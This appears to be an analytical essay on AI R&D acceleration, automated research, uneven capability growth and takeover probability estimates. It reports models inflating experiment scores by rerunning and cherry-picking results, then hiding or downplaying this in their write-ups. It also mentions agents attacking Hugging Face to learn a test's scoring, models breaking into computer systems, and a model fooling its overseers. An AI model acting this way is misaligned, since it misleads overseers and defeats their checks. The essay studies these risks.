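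Her calculation is also a reason for caution, because if doubling the rate of progress takes a tenfold increase in researchers' speed, doubling it again would take an increase several times as large. AI might provide that, but the loop would need much more help from AI at each stage to keep accelerating.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. METR's report also acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

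Speeding up research is easier than doing it without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the harder task that Epoch AI ran in October. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a method human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two models tested had seen that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results.

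Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's did not improve performance. A more generous assessment gave Sol 35%, but Epoch reduced that figure because Sol's method made training much slower and some of its gains fell outside the rules. Sol seems to have got its improvement by copying methods it already knew.

Both models exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best ones, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Their reasoning included statements that this would inflate their scores. Sol didn't mention the repeated runs in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A researcher who used such a model would have to check all its work, which would use up part of the time saved.

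Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reproducing the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are still bottlenecks.

These results are compatible with METR's. At Anthropic, people could still choose the problems, supply ideas and notice false claims, while AI did much of the rest. Epoch's test is a better guide to whether a company could do without its researchers, though it covers only one problem and newer models have since appeared. AI research also requires a combination of abilities. If an automated researcher needs to be good at programming, ideas, experiments and honest reporting, it won't arrive until the weakest of these is good enough, however fast its programming improves.

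### Would automated research supply everything else?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) disputes the assumption, made in many forecasts, that an AI able to carry out AI research by itself would soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to improve its scores on tests without gaining the same ability in the world.

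He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the internet contains a vast amount of the work itself, as code. For most other jobs, it contains descriptions and advice but no record of each step. Training a model on such text is like teaching it chess from commentary instead of games. The model could learn to write well about chess and still play badly. A model that could predict every word of a president's biography might still be unable to win an election.

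Reed considers several replies. Better algorithms might let AI learn from much less data, but he answers that this doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. AI might create practice data by simulation, but an isolated system can't easily check whether its simulation is right. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. Some information also doesn't exist until people act; for example, nobody knows exactly what customers will buy until somebody offers it to them.

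Another reply is that AI could learn on the job, as people do. Reed doubts that isolated AI researchers could perfect this skill without a wide range of real problems to test it on, though he does not rule it out. He therefore expects general superintelligence to come through use across the economy, which would be slow, expensive and visible to other people.

Evidence from real work gives his argument some support. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

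Other evidence suggests that learning on the job may not remain an obstacle for long. Epoch gave models ten attempts at a board game and measured how much they improved. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially, by almost as much as people do. But a model can't practise a merger or an election ten times the way it can practise a game that has clear rules and can be replayed within hours.

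The AI Futures Project's forecast requires a strong link between research ability and other abilities. Suppose someone gives a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of AI that surpasses experts at virtually everything by then. The broader AI would also be a superhuman researcher, so this person must think that if a superhuman researcher arrives by the deadline, there is a 71% chance that the broader AI will too. If Reed persuaded them to lower that figure to 10%, their forecast for the broader AI would fall from 50% to 7%.

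Reed's argument is good evidence against a very fast transition to general superintelligence, but weaker evidence against danger. Catastrophe might require only a few abilities, and some of these are easy to practise inside a data centre. A model can attack simulated computer networks millions of times and learn at once whether it succeeded. Winning people's trust over several years would be much harder to practise. AI companies can also give their models some real-world practice through the agents they already sell, if customers let them use the data. The need for such practice may therefore slow progress for a while without stopping it.

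### More warning or a bigger surprise

Uneven progress can delay danger from AI. In the example where AI needs both abilities to be dangerous and neither affects the other, it becomes dangerous after eight years. If X and Y had both started at 50 and gained 12.5 points a year, their average would have matched the example's throughout, but AI would have become dangerous after only 2.4 years.

Uneven progress can also give people warning. In the uneven case, Y takes seven years longer than X to reach 80, so people have that time to study systems that have one dangerous ability but lack the other. The attacks of summer 2026 were this kind of warning. Models broke into real computer systems without causing a catastrophe, and Anthropic added tests based on the incidents.

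The drawback is that the system is much stronger in other ways when it gains the last ability it needs to be dangerous. With even progress, X and Y would both be at 80 when AI became dangerous, whereas with uneven progress X would already be at 220 when Y reached 80. Defences that could stop a system with both abilities at 80 might fail completely against one with X at 220.

The last ability can also seem to arrive suddenly even if progress is steady. Suppose that a plan has 500 independent steps, that all of them must go right, and that errors can't be corrected. Suppose also that a model's error rate per step halves every year.

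| Year | Errors per step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.125% | 54% |

Someone who checked only whether the plan worked would see it fail almost every time at first, then succeed more than half the time three years later. Measuring the error rate would let them anticipate this change. Models that can notice and correct their mistakes would do better than these figures, and their improvement could be less abrupt.

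A warning is useful only if someone can see it. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Some of the best evidence is also private. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Even the AI Futures Project, which follows the subject closely, changed its forecasts by more in three months than it had thought likely.

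People must also act on the warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think accidents are one of the most plausible routes to a ban on more powerful AI. They imagine a safety technology stopping an AI before it destroys a small city. Since nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and a later system defeats the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing small accidents may therefore make a later catastrophe more likely.

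They recommend "accident leveraging", which means using accidents and near-accidents to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let every accident happen. Leveraging seems most reasonable for near-accidents, since a company can publish what almost went wrong without anyone being hurt. But near-accidents are also easier to ignore.

Whether uneven progress makes people safer therefore depends a good deal on which ability comes first. If AI were far ahead at translation and behind at everything else, the gap might last for decades. But AI is now particularly strong at programming and at research with clearly defined goals, the abilities most likely to help it close the other gaps. In the example where X quadruples Y's growth, the seven years of warning shrink to 21 months, and X still reaches 115 by the time AI becomes dangerous.

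### Multiplying the chances of survival

A date for dangerous AI is not yet a probability of catastrophe. Cappelen and his co-authors estimate that probability by multiplying the chances that their four survival stories fail. If t, c, a and o are the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each given that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o).

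People who place their hopes in different safeguards can judge the same risk very differently. Cappelen and colleagues describe one person who puts most faith in alignment and another who puts most faith in a ban.

| | Hopes for alignment | Hopes for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau succeeds | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau succeeds | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment succeeds | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight succeeds | 40% | 10% |
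| AI destroys humanity | 21.6% | 47.9% |

For the person who hopes for alignment, there is a 24% chance that the last three stories all fail (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6), so the total risk is 24% of the chance that there is no technical plateau. Raising the chance of a plateau from 10% to 50% lowers the risk from 21.6% to 12%, and raising it to 90% lowers the risk to 2.4%. The other safeguards therefore matter unless a plateau is very likely.

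The chance of a plateau depends on the shape of the danger region. Suppose a catastrophe involves three abilities, each with an 80% chance of eventually reaching a dangerous level, as in the earlier example. If it requires all three and they are independent, a permanent halt in any one of them would protect humanity. The chance of a plateau is then 49%, and this person's risk is about 12%. If any one ability is enough, the chance of a plateau is under 1% and the risk is about 24%. If the abilities advance and stall together, the risk is about 19%. The risk can therefore double even if each ability's chance of reaching a dangerous level and the effectiveness of the other safeguards stay the same.

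The formula also requires estimates of each safeguard's chance of failure given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose that alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of success overall. If they were independent, both would fail 25% of the time. But a model that has fooled its developers about its goals may also be good at fooling the people who oversee it later. If oversight would work only 20% of the time once alignment had failed, both would fail 40% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues define the probabilities correctly, but someone who fills in the table from intuition could easily use the overall chances instead.

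*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides up the problem differently. It multiplies the chance of transformative AI by the chance that AI takes over and the chance that the takeover ends badly. If those chances were 80%, 50% and 55%, the result would be 22%. As with a technical plateau, halving the chance of transformative AI halves the result.

A single chain of this kind can leave out other routes to the same outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that multiplying capability, autonomy and access together would hide important differences between mechanisms. It separates permanent disasters that follow a catastrophe from those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. The probabilities of these two routes are added together, so if the first had a 10% chance and the second 5%, the total would be 15%. A safeguard that completely blocked the first route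 would leave a third of the risk.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for such estimates and no record of similar events. The calculations are most useful for finding which assumption two people disagree about.

### A three-year warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (2026), a Forbes Australia article on that year's Hinton Lectures, reported the remark. Christiano worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

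The behaviour he describes is real. Epoch's models inflated their results, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. But for a takeover, the systems would also have to be able to defeat people who resist, and people would have to fail to stop them in time. He gave no number for "high" in the remark, but if it meant 30%, and a takeover required three independent things to go wrong, each would need a chance of about 67%. If the same weakness in training made all three more likely, a forecaster could reach 30% while giving each one a lower chance.

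Christiano's forecast has a deadline, so it is easier to prove wrong than Cappelen and colleagues' conclusion. A technical plateau in their sense would have to last thousands of years. But a takeover before the end of 2029 might be unlikely if just one necessary ability, such as managing a long campaign against human opposition, did not arrive until 2030.
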